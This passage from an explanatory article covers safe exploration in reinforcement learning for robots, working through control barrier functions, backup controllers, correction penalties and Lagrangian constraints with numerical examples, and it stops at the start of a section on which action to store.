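# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with control barrier functions and imperfect dynamic models

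## Why learning by trial and error needs a model to be safe

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious damage. It arises in reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. A robot that learns this way starts with almost no information about its task, and its early attempts can break the robot or hurt someone nearby.

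One common remedy is a safety filter, a module between the learning program and the robot's motors. The filter uses a mathematical model of how the robot moves to check each proposed action, and replaces any action that leads towards danger with the nearest one that does not. Many such filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's situation that is positive where the robot is safe and falls to zero where danger begins. With an exact model, it can be possible to prove that the filter keeps the robot safe. Nobody has an exact model of a real robot, so much of the research on these filters is about handling model errors.

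### A robot, a goal and an obstacle

A small robot has to cross a flat floor to a marked goal without entering a circular danger area. It has two driven wheels side by side and a third that rolls freely behind them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built a very similar task into Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that researchers still use to compare safe learning methods.

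The *state* is a list of numbers giving the robot's position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and the danger area. The *action* is a pair of wheel commands. At each time step the learning program, or *agent*, reads the state and picks an action. It then receives a *reward*, here a small bonus for moving closer to the goal and another for reaching it. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run of fixed length (1,000 steps in Safety Gym), after which the robot starts again with a new floor layout. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

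A robot that always took the best action it knew of might settle for a long route and never find the short one. So the agent also needs *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* that some of the actions an agent tries in the hope of a better reward later will be unsafe.

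### Finding the obstacle by driving into it

Nothing so far tells the robot that the danger area is dangerous. The designer can attach a penalty to it, but a *model-free* learner, which has no equations for predicting what an action will do, learns about the penalty by incurring it. Incurring it once is rarely enough, because a neural network needs many examples before it generalises. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard model-free methods that keep no store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. Storing past experience reduces the repetition but can't prevent the first collision.

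*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, a 2026 study of small racing cars, reports that training one driving policy involved 20 million simulated time steps and 15,747 collisions. The training took 48 hours on a desktop computer and would not have been feasible with a physical car.

An algorithm that starts with no information cannot learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a problem with two actions, one of unlimited benefit and one of unlimited harm, in which the agent can only guess which is which. They also prove a version in which the agent may refuse to act. On each of T rounds, it either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to an action. Every situation it meets is at a distance T from anything familiar. Suppose that committing gives a reward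 of 1 each time in one possible world, and a loss that grows with the distance in another. Abstaining reveals nothing about which world the agent is in, so every algorithm either risks a loss proportional to T by committing at least once or risks forgoing a gain of T by never committing.

Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm whose average loss per round, measured against the best possible choices, shrinks towards zero. It assumes that situations come from a fixed distribution and that similar situations have similar outcomes. It also needs a familiar region where acting is known to be beneficial, and the option to do nothing without harm. A moving robot often lacks that option. If its motors are cut at speed, it keeps rolling, and whether its braking distance is short enough to avoid an obstacle depends on its dynamics.

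*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the safe exploration problem, compares the choice to learning about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book about them. Like the book, equations of motion provide information about danger before the learner encounters it. Other prior knowledge, such as human demonstrations or a starting policy already shown to be safe, can also provide some of this information. But some knowledge has to come from outside the trial and error, and rough equations of motion are easy to write down for wheeled robots.

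### Moving the collisions into a simulator

Most successful robot learning avoids real crashes by training the policy in a simulator and then copying it onto the hardware. This still relies on a model, because the simulator is one. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) use the term *reality gap* for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and *performance gap* for the difference in the total reward that one policy earns in the two. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap isn't, provided the policy tolerates the differences.

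It can also be large, and training tends to make it larger because the learning algorithm keeps whatever scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy can endanger the robot and the people around it. Safety is especially at risk when, as with our wheeled robot, the fastest route to the goal runs along the edge of the danger area. A well-trained policy then leaves about as little room as the simulated tyres allow, and the robot slides into the danger area if the real floor is slightly more slippery than the simulated one.

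Engineers usually respond by randomly varying the simulator's friction, mass and other properties during training, so that the policy has to work across a range of conditions. In experiments with a scaled racing car, *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that moderate variation improved transfer to hardware, but heavy variation of every parameter made the policy worse because it had to suit too many different cars.

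Some groups train on physical hardware instead of in a simulator. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) describes a one-tenth-scale racing car that learned on a physical track and beat a strong conventional controller by up to 11.5% in lap time. Collisions are less serious for such cars because, as *ReBound* (2026) notes, a small vehicle can recover from most of them within seconds. A delivery van can't, so a machine like that needs some way to prevent collisions while it learns.

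### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for two quite different requirements. The weaker one limits the expected total cost. Let c_t equal 1 if the robot is somewhere it should not be at step t, and 0 otherwise. The requirement is then

E[ c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N ] ≤ d

where N is the length of the episode, E means the average over many episodes, and d is a threshold that the designer picks. (Here d is just a number; the same letter does another job in the equations of motion below.)

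*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the simulator, illustrates the idea with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues set the limit d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in danger and still satisfy the constraint. Because the limit applies to an average, half the episodes could have no violations and the other half could have 50 each.

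The stronger requirement is a *hard constraint*, which requires c_t = 0 at every step, with no averaging. This is the natural requirement for collisions, since later safe runs don't undo the damage. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places a probabilistic constraint between the averaged and hard constraints, requiring each step to be safe with probability at least p. Even a high p can leave a violation likely over many steps. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is only about 37%.

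In theory, setting d = 0 turns the expected-cost limit into a hard constraint, because costs can't be negative and so average zero only if violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this, and notes that most earlier work on safe RL sets the threshold above zero. But *SB-TRPO* requires only the finished policy to be safe, and assumes that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

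It also matters when the constraint has to hold. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that are safe once training has converged from methods that require every intermediate policy to be safe too. In the Safety Gym results, one standard method adjusts a penalty, much like the collision fine, during training. By the end, it came close to the cost limit on average across 18 tasks. Over all of training, however, its robots still accumulated costs at about a quarter of the rate of robots trained with no constraint, and they finished with about a quarter of the reward.

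A safety filter has the demanding aim of enforcing a hard constraint throughout training. Zhao and colleagues note that, to achieve this, barrier methods need substantial prior knowledge of the environment and restrict the robot to a smaller range of behaviour than methods that become safe only at the end of training.

Experiments sometimes mix the two meanings. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, aim to enforce hard constraints with a barrier filter. In their simulated tests, however, the learning algorithm behind the filter has a target of 25 unsafe steps per 2,000-step episode, so a good score still allows a fair number of violations.

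### The equations of motion

Most barrier filters describe the robot with an equation of this form:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d

Here x is the state, a column of numbers, and dx/dt is the rate at which each number is changing. The term f(x) is the change that would happen with all commands at zero; for example, a rolling robot would keep rolling. The action is u, and g(x) is how strongly each command acts on each part of the state. The *disturbance*, d, is any change the other terms don't account for. Engineers call this form *control-affine* because u is only multiplied by g(x) and added, never squared or put inside a sine. This simplicity lets a computer find the nearest safe action many times a second.

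For the wheeled robot, let the state be its position (p_x, p_y), its heading θ and its forward speed v, and let the action be the left and right wheel commands c_L and c_R. A pared-down version of the model that Kalaria and colleagues use is:

- dp_x/dt = v cos θ
- dp_y/dt = v sin θ
- dθ/dt = K_3 (c_R − c_L)
- dv/dt = K_1 (K_2 (c_L + c_R) − v)

The robot moves in the direction it points. It turns when the wheel commands c_L and c_R differ, and its speed approaches a value proportional to their sum. The constants K_1, K_2 and K_3 come from earlier measurements. In the general equation, f(x) has the components v cos θ, v sin θ, 0 and −K_1 v, and g(x) contains the factors that multiply c_L and c_R.

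These four lines are a *nominal model*, the approximate equations the filter starts with. A hat marks the approximation: f̂ and ĝ are the nominal versions of the true f and g. If w stands for outside forces, the disturbance that the filter faces is

d = (f(x) − f̂(x)) + (g(x) − ĝ(x))u + w

The middle term contains the action u, so part of the disturbance depends on what the robot is doing. If the model gets the motors' strength wrong, the error grows with the size of the command.

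### Three sources of error

The nominal model above leaves out sideways motion, so the filter works as if the robot never skids. Real tyres slip in fast turns, and Kalaria and colleagues note that skidding is a bigger problem for the two-wheeled robot than for Safety Gym's simpler Point robot. Other errors are in the model's constants. A payload changes the mass, friction is hard to measure and changes with wear, and a battery delivers less voltage under heavy load, which Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators rarely include. Many of these errors are repeatable. The same turn at the same speed on the same floor produces roughly the same skid, so a robot may be able to learn such errors from data.

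Wind is the standard example of an outside force. It changes with time, and the next gust can't be predicted from the robot's position and speed. In simulations, Kalaria and colleagues subject the two-wheeled robot to a wind equivalent to an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², with a direction that keeps turning. A steady push of that strength would move a robot about 30 cm off its predicted path in half a second, which is enough to matter near an obstacle.

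The filter doesn't have access to the true state x, only to sensor measurements of it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) separates measurement error from other errors by using two equations, one for how the state changes and one for how the sensors measure it, each with its own noise term. This separation is useful because a robot with perfect equations of motion could still overestimate its distance from an obstacle by 10 cm. The control-affine equation has no term for this error. Many simulators add simple random noise to sensor readings, but according to Aljalbout and colleagues, real sensor noise often depends on the robot's state and persists from one reading to the next.

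If the sensors place a robot a hand's breadth to the left of where it expected to be, the cause might be a skid, a gust or a bad reading, and the robot may not be able to tell which. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying the same commands in simulation and on the hardware to expose errors in the physics, and warns that any gap between the two grows once the robot is choosing its own actions. Each error changes the state from which the robot picks its next action, so a small error early in a turn can become a large one by the end.

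## How a control barrier function filters an action

The filter is easiest to understand if we first assume that the model's equations of motion are exact, so the disturbance d is zero and the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u.

### The barrier condition

The designer first chooses a function h that assigns a number to each state x. The *safe set* consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. For the wheeled robot, h could be the distance to the centre of the danger area minus the area's radius, which is how many metres the robot is from the area's edge.

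As the robot moves, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

The term L_f h is the *Lie derivative* of h along f. It is the slope of h in each state variable times the rate at which f changes that variable, summed over all the state variables. This sum is the rate at which h would change if all commands were zero. L_g h is the same calculation for g. It has one entry per command, equal to the amount that one unit of that command adds to dh/dt.

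The barrier condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −βh(x)

where β is a positive number, in units of "per second", that the designer picks. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes under the action u, and the right side is the fastest loss the condition permits. Far from danger, h is large and almost any action passes. Close to danger the permitted loss is small, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. A function h is a *control barrier function* if, in every state, at least one allowed action satisfies this condition.

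Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in a set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary (provided the slope of h isn't zero there). But a filter that used only Nagumo's condition would do nothing until the robot reached the boundary. Guerrier and colleagues point out that if dh/dt ≥ 0 were required everywhere, the robot could never give up any of its margin, which would make many tasks impossible. The term −βh is a compromise that lets the robot approach the boundary at a decreasing rate. Ames and colleagues also allow βh to be replaced by any strictly increasing function of h that equals zero when h = 0.

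### Why h never becomes negative

The proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(βt). The product changes at the rate e^(βt)(dh/dt + βh), and the barrier condition makes the bracket zero or positive, so the product never falls below its initial value h(0). Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−βt)

With β = 1 per second, the robot can lose at most 63% of its remaining margin each second. The margin therefore shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, which never falls below zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. This property is called *forward invariance*.

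The full theorem also requires the filtered action to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the action by no more than a fixed multiple of that change. Otherwise the equation of motion might not have a well-defined solution. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the kind of filter described below has this property.

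The theorem also has a converse: if some controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h satisfies the general version of the barrier condition on that set, again provided the slope of h isn't zero on the boundary. The general condition therefore doesn't rule out any such set, but a particular choice of β can still be more cautious than necessary.

The condition also applies outside the safe set, where h is negative. There −βh is positive, so the robot has to increase h. Ames and colleagues note that this drives the robot back if noise or model error has pushed it out. The earliest control barrier functions didn't have this benefit, because they grew to infinity at the boundary.

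### Finding the nearest safe action

Let u_RL be the action that the policy proposes. The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −βh(x)

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The unknown here is u, and the constraint is linear in u because the equations of motion are control-affine.

With one constraint and no limits on the action, a formula gives the answer directly. Write a for L_g h as a column of numbers and b for −βh − L_f h, so that the constraint becomes a·u ≥ b. Then

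- if a·u_RL ≥ b, the filter passes on u_RL unchanged;
- otherwise it passes on u_RL + a(b − a·u_RL)/‖a‖².

In the second case, the proposed action falls short of the constraint by b − a·u_RL. The filter makes up exactly that amount by moving the action in the direction a, which raises dh/dt fastest. The *correction* is the difference between the proposed action and the action passed on.

Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and an obstacle lies 0.5 m to the east. The policy proposes 1.0 m/s east and 0.4 m/s north. With β = 1 per second, the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.5 m/s. The filter therefore reduces the eastward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the northward speed unchanged, so the robot can still move past the obstacle.

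*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula because it trains policies in 4,096 simulated environments at once, and solving an optimisation problem numerically at every step would be slow. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) keeps the numerical solver so that it can impose limits on the action. It also weights the parts of the correction, so a designer could, for example, make the filter adjust steering more than braking.

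### A cart approaching a wall

The simplest example has one dimension. A cart moves along a straight track towards a wall, and the action u is its speed towards the wall, which the cart adopts immediately. Let h be the distance left. Then dh/dt = −u, so L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1, and the barrier condition reduces to

u ≤ βh

The filter passes on the smaller of u_RL and βh.

Suppose the cart starts 2 m from the wall, β is 1 per second, and the policy always proposes 1 m/s. The filter acts every half second, and the cart holds its speed in between.

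| Time (s) | Distance h (m) | Proposed speed (m/s) | Limit βh (m/s) | Speed after filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.000 | 1.0 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.0 | 1.500 | 1.000 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2.0 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The filter doesn't change the cart's speed for the first metre. After that, the cart's distance to the wall halves at every step, so the cart never touches it. With β = 4 per second and a filter that acts continuously, the cart could keep its full speed until it was 25 cm from the wall. A smaller β makes the filter start slowing the cart farther from the wall. The guarantee holds only if the cart moves at exactly the commanded speed, so a push from behind would invalidate it.

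### Acting in steps

The cart in the table gets closer to the wall than the exponential bound allows. With continuous filtering, it would be 1 m away at 1.0 s and e^(−1.5) m, or about 22 cm, away at 2.5 s. In the table, it is 12.5 cm away at 2.5 s because it holds each speed for half a second while the speed limit falls as it moves.

Longer steps make this dangerous. A cart that moves at the limit βh for a time Δt ends up h(1 − βΔt) from the wall, which is negative if Δt is longer than 1/β. With β = 1 per second and steps of 1.5 s, a cart 1 m from the wall could set off at 1 m/s and hit it.

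Digital controllers and RL simulators all work in steps, so many filters use a discrete-time condition instead:

h(next state) ≥ ρh(present state), with ρ between 0 and 1

After k steps, h is at least ρ^k times its initial value. For the cart, this condition is the same as u ≤ βh when ρ = 1 − βΔt, so ρ = 0.5 in the table. In general, though, the value of h at the next state is not linear in u, so the filter is no longer a simple quadratic program.

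Yang and colleagues therefore keep the continuous-time condition and work out how much safety the steps cost. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, and under some technical assumptions, they prove that

h after k steps ≥ (1 − βΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(βΔt)

Here μ limits the error from treating h as a straight line over one step, and it shrinks faster than the step length. The cart has μ = 0 because its h is a straight line. A curved boundary can produce a small violation. For example, the continuous-time condition allows a robot at the fence of a round pen with a radius of 1 m to move along the fence at 1 m/s, since it isn't moving outwards at that instant. If the robot holds its course for 0.1 s, it ends up 5 mm outside the pen, compared with 0.05 mm for a step of 0.01 s. Yang and colleagues consider steps of up to about 0.01 s short enough in typical simulations. A designer who needs a strict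 guarantee can add a margin to h to cover the last term of the bound.

### When the action changes the speed

Few robots can change their speed instantly, so suppose now that the action u is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, and v is its speed. Then dh/dt = −v, which doesn't contain u. L_g h is therefore zero, and the action can't affect whether the barrier condition holds at this instant.

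Differentiating h a second time gives −u, so the action now appears. The number of differentiations needed before the action appears is the *relative degree*, so this constraint has relative degree two. The wheeled robot's distance from the danger area also has relative degree two, because the wheel commands change the robot's speed and heading, which then change its position.

A *high-order control barrier function* applies the barrier idea once for each differentiation. Cheng and colleagues define a sequence of functions, which for relative degree two begins with h and continues with

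φ_1 = dh/dt + β_1 h

If φ_1 ≥ 0 at all times, then h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and stays non-negative. To keep φ_1 non-negative, the filter requires dφ_1/dt + β_2 φ_1 ≥ 0, and this inequality does contain the action. For the cart, φ_1 = β_1 h − v, and the requirement becomes

u ≤ β_1β_2 h − (β_1 + β_2)v

With both constants equal to 1, the acceleration can be at most h − 2v. A cart 2 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s may hold its speed but not increase it. At the same speed 1 m from the wall, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more.

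The guarantee now also requires φ_1 to be non-negative at the start. A cart that starts 1 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, is in the original safe set, but φ_1 is −1, so the proof doesn't apply.

Some designers avoid the second differentiation by including speed in h. In an adaptive cruise control example, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead and τ is a minimum time gap. For the cart, this h equals φ_1/β_1 when τ = 1/β_1.

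Ames and colleagues also describe a simulated two-legged robot that walks across stepping stones. The swinging foot must land on each stone, but this constraint applies only at the end of a step, and a barrier has to hold at every moment. They instead require the foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, which guides it to the stone. Both are position constraints with relative degree two, and the robot satisfied them over stones at varying distances.

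### Several obstacles at once

With several obstacles, the designer can give each its own h and add one constraint per obstacle to the quadratic program. Cheng and colleagues do this for a simulated robot with three obstacles. If the robot can set its velocity directly and the obstacles don't move, the constraints never conflict inside the safe set, because standing still satisfies all of them. If the robot has momentum, a manoeuvre that avoids one obstacle can carry it into another.

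Another approach uses a single h equal to the smallest of the individual ones. Yang and colleagues do this for a world with several round obstacles and four walls. Only the nearest obstacle then matters, and the closed-form filter still applies. But the slope of h jumps where two obstacles are equally near.

A *soft minimum* removes the kink. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, define it for N numbers z_1, …, z_N as

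softmin = −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρz_1) + … + e^(−ρz_N))

where ρ is now a sharpness setting. The result is smooth and never larger than the true minimum, so it errs on the safe side. The error is at most (log N)/ρ. With ρ = 20, two obstacles that are each 1 m away give a soft minimum of about 0.97 m. Rabiee and Hoagg use the same setting to combine six obstacles and an outer wall into one function, for which the error can't exceed about 0.1. A larger ρ reduces the error but makes the slope of h change more sharply, which can make the commands jerky.

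### When the brakes are too weak

So far we have assumed that the cart can brake as hard as the filter requires. If its brakes can decelerate it by at most 2 m/s², it needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v.

Suppose a cart is 5 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s. Its distance h is 5 and φ_1 = 5 − 5 = 0, so neither is negative. But the cart needs 6.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the filter does. Distance is therefore not a valid barrier for this cart, because some states that count as safe leave no allowed action that keeps the cart safe.

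A cart 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 3 m/s can stop in 2.25 m, so it can still avoid the wall. However, the high-order condition requires braking at 3 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution.

The remedy is to use a smaller safe set that accounts for the brakes. *Control invariant* sets are those in which some allowed sequence of actions can keep the robot forever. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the task usually dictates the safety constraints, and the resulting set may not be control invariant, so designers commonly construct a subset that is. For the cart, a suitable barrier is

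h_B = h − v²/4

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking h_B stays constant, so an allowed action always exists as long as h_B ≥ 0. The cart at 5 m and 5 m/s has h_B = −1.25 and is now correctly outside the safe set. The cart at 3 m and 3 m/s has h_B = 0.75, and with β = 1 per second the new condition requires braking at only 1.5 m/s².

Few robots have a stopping distance that fits in such a short formula. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes checking whether a proposed h is a valid barrier as "notoriously challenging", particularly for nonlinear systems with tight limits on the action. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) had already addressed actuator limits in cruise control and lane keeping.

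One way to construct a valid h is to have a computer search for a polynomial using *sum-of-squares programming*, as Ames and colleagues describe. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, so the computer can verify an inequality over an entire region without testing every point. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the usual procedure holds one group fixed while solving for the other, then swaps them. This has worked for lane keeping and cruise control, where the models have few state variables.

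Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates the states from which a system can still avoid danger, typically on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for a robot with four state variables and 10^20 for one with ten.

### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

A *backup barrier* avoids computing the whole set in advance. Instead, the filter checks at each step whether the robot could still carry out an emergency manoeuvre. The designer supplies a *backup controller*, such as full braking, and a small *backup set* in which that controller is known to keep the robot safe forever, such as standing nearly still away from obstacles. From the present state, the filter simulates the backup controller for a time T and computes

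h_*(x) = the smaller of (lowest h along the way) and (h_b at time T)

where h_b ≥ 0 defines the backup set. If h_* ≥ 0, the manoeuvre stays safe and ends in the backup set. The states with h_* ≥ 0 form a control invariant set, because a robot in one of them can always start the manoeuvre and finish it. For the cart with weak brakes, a long enough simulation of full braking gives the same safe states as h_B.

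The policy can therefore do something else as long as the escape route remains open. h_* has kinks because it is a minimum over many moments. Earlier versions imposed a separate constraint for each sampled moment of the simulated manoeuvre, so longer manoeuvres made the quadratic program larger. Rabiee and Hoagg replace these constraints with a single one based on the soft minimum.

Rabiee and Hoagg also handle the case where the quadratic program has no solution. At each step, their filter calculates the best value of the constraint that any allowed action could achieve. As this value or h approaches a threshold, the filter gradually blends its action with the backup controller's, and beyond the threshold it uses the backup controller alone. They prove that the resulting action is continuous and always within the allowed limits.

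The filter checks the simulated manoeuvre only at sampled times, and h could dip below zero in between. The proof that the robot stays safe at every moment therefore also needs a margin on h. This margin equals half the time between samples, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the state can change under the backup controller and by the steepest slope of h.

Rabiee and Hoagg test the filter on a simulated ground robot that has limited acceleration and turning rate and must avoid the six obstacles and the wall. The backup controller brakes in a straight line, and the filter looks one second ahead in 50 steps. The robot reached all three goals without violating a constraint, but they set the margin to zero, so the result doesn't demonstrate the full guarantee. The safe set allows speeds of up to 9 units, but the robot must be able to slow to near standstill within the one-second horizon.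 Its maximum deceleration is 4 units, so the filter effectively caps its speed at a little over 4.

A longer horizon would help this robot, but not every system. Rabiee and Hoagg describe a pendulum, which a motor of limited strength balances upright, for which extending the horizon no longer enlarged the set that the backup controller could protect. When the pendulum started at rest 2.7 radians from upright, inside the safe set but outside the protected one, it left the safe set. They therefore allow several backup controllers. A state counts as safe if any one of them can complete its manoeuvre, and a soft maximum combines the results into one smooth barrier.

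### Learning a better backup

The protected set depends heavily on the backup controller, and a poor controller makes the filter reject actions that a better one would allow. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add a neural network to the hand-designed backup controllers and train it by reinforcement learning. Even an untrained network does not threaten safety, because the filter relies on it only in states where the simulated manoeuvre stays safe and reaches a backup set, and can use the original controllers elsewhere. As the network improves, the region that the robot can safely explore grows. They demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum, which has only two state variables.

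In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) apply a similar idea to larger systems. They start with a small set of states around an equilibrium, where a simple linear controller provably keeps the robot safe. A neural network learns to bring the robot into this set quickly from as many other states as possible. The network doesn't need to be verified, because the filter simulates its manoeuvre at every step and accepts it only if it succeeds. A second policy then learns the task, with its actions passing through the filter.

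Yun and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping and on a quadrotor with ten state variables flying a loop. They report no safety violations in either task and better performance than every method they compared it with. They keep the separate constraints for different moments of the manoeuvre. Rabiee and Hoagg had objected that earlier filters of this type didn't guarantee a solution, but Yun and colleagues cite a proof that the backup action always satisfies the constraints inside the protected set. They prefer to train a faster backup partly because extending the horizon adds constraints.

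Another option is to enlarge the backup set, which gives a manoeuvre a bigger target to reach. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) does this with sum-of-squares programming. All these filters simulate the robot's motion over the entire manoeuvre, so any model error can grow throughout it. The guarantee of Yun and colleagues therefore assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

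## How the filter takes part in training

Most recent methods put the filter inside the training loop, where it changes both what the robot does and what the policy learns. They do this because a filter added after training can't protect the robot while it learns, and the policy would have no training with the filter.

### One training step

Take the robot from the earlier example, which sets its velocity directly and has an obstacle 0.5 m to the east. With β = 1 per second, one step of training goes as follows:

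1. The policy reads the state and proposes an action u_RL of 1.0 m/s east and 0.4 m/s north.
2. The filter finds the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition. This action, u_safe, is 0.5 m/s east and 0.4 m/s north.
3. The robot executes u_safe, which leads to a new state and a reward R.
4. The learning algorithm stores a record of the step. Once it has enough records, it adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

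A record normally contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The filter can replace the policy's action with a corrected one, so the designer has to decide which of the two to store and whether the reward should depend on the correction.

### Overriding an action and penalising it

In step 2, the filter overrides the proposed action before the robot can execute it, so the protection works from the start of training, even if the policy is still random. A penalty only lowers the reward, so the robot still executes the unsafe action, and its behaviour improves later if learning goes well. Papers often say "penalise" when the algorithm overrides the action or does both, so it is worth checking which action reaches the motors.

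Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested penalizing the learner for corrections and overriding its actions separately on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. In some runs, the learner received a penalty for the filter's correction, but the drone still carried out the original action. This reduced constraint violations during training. Overriding the learner's actions reduced violations to nearly zero, especially when every episode also started from a safe state.

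### Paying for corrections

The usual correction penalty changes the reward to

R − α‖u_RL − u_safe‖²

where α is a weight that the designer picks. In the example, the correction is 0.5 m/s, so with α = 1 the reward falls by 0.25. A proposal of 2.0 m/s east would need a correction of 1.5 m/s and cost 2.25. Actions that the filter leaves unchanged cost nothing.

A penalty is useful even when the filter already prevents the harm. The filter changes proposals of 1.0, 2.0 and 5.0 m/s east to 0.5 m/s, so without a penalty all three lead to the same reward and the same next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the total future reward from a state and an action, and then shift the policy towards actions with higher predictions. With aliasing,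 an accurate critic gives the same prediction for all three proposals, so its predictions don't shift the policy back towards the safe actions.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a quadrotor in one fixed state. After 50 updates, the policy's action was still unsafe, and the filtered action wasn't the best safe action. The squared penalty solves the problem by giving the critic a slope that points towards the safe actions and gets steeper the further an action is from them.

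Another approach is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. With one constraint, the closed-form filter has the derivative

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

whenever it intervenes, where I is the identity matrix and a is L_g h written as a column, as before. This matrix removes any change in the direction of a. In the example, a points west, so a small change in the proposed eastward speed has no effect on the filtered action, while a change in the northward speed passes through in full. The lost slope is now exact, whereas a critic only approximates it and its errors can leave some slope to follow. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more damage to this approach, although with a suitable extra penalty it can match or outperform the version that leaves the filter in the environment.

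A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount whenever the filter intervenes. It distinguishes safe proposals from unsafe ones, but it penalizes proposals of 0.51 m/s and 5.0 m/s equally. Even so, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that a constant penalty improved training on their benchmarks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared correction. Some designers instead apply a fixed penalty to actual violations, but then the learner gets no warning until the robot has left the safe set.

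With the filter in place, a correction penalty doesn't have to reduce the best achievable reward. Any policy can be changed to propose the filtered version of each of its actions. The robot then moves exactly as before, but the filter has nothing to correct, so the penalty is zero. This argument works for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state. A policy that explores by adding random noise will sometimes propose actions that overshoot the boundary, and a large penalty weight α can teach it to stay farther away than it needs to.

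### Lagrangian penalties

*PPO-Lagrangian* penalises expected cost instead of corrections. Its first part, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), is a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The second part is a price on cost, λ, that the algorithm adjusts during training, like the collision fine in OpenAI's example. The algorithm tries to maximise

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

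where d is the limit on the expected total cost. After each batch of episodes, it also updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

Here η sets how fast the price changes. The price rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

A Lagrangian learner adjusts the penalty weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to pick a fixed one. But the robot still has to enter danger before the weight can adjust. The constraint also applies only to an average, so it permits rare catastrophic failures, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. A designer can combine a Lagrangian learner with a filter, as Kalaria and colleagues do in RES-DOB-CBF, which a later section covers.

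### Which action to store

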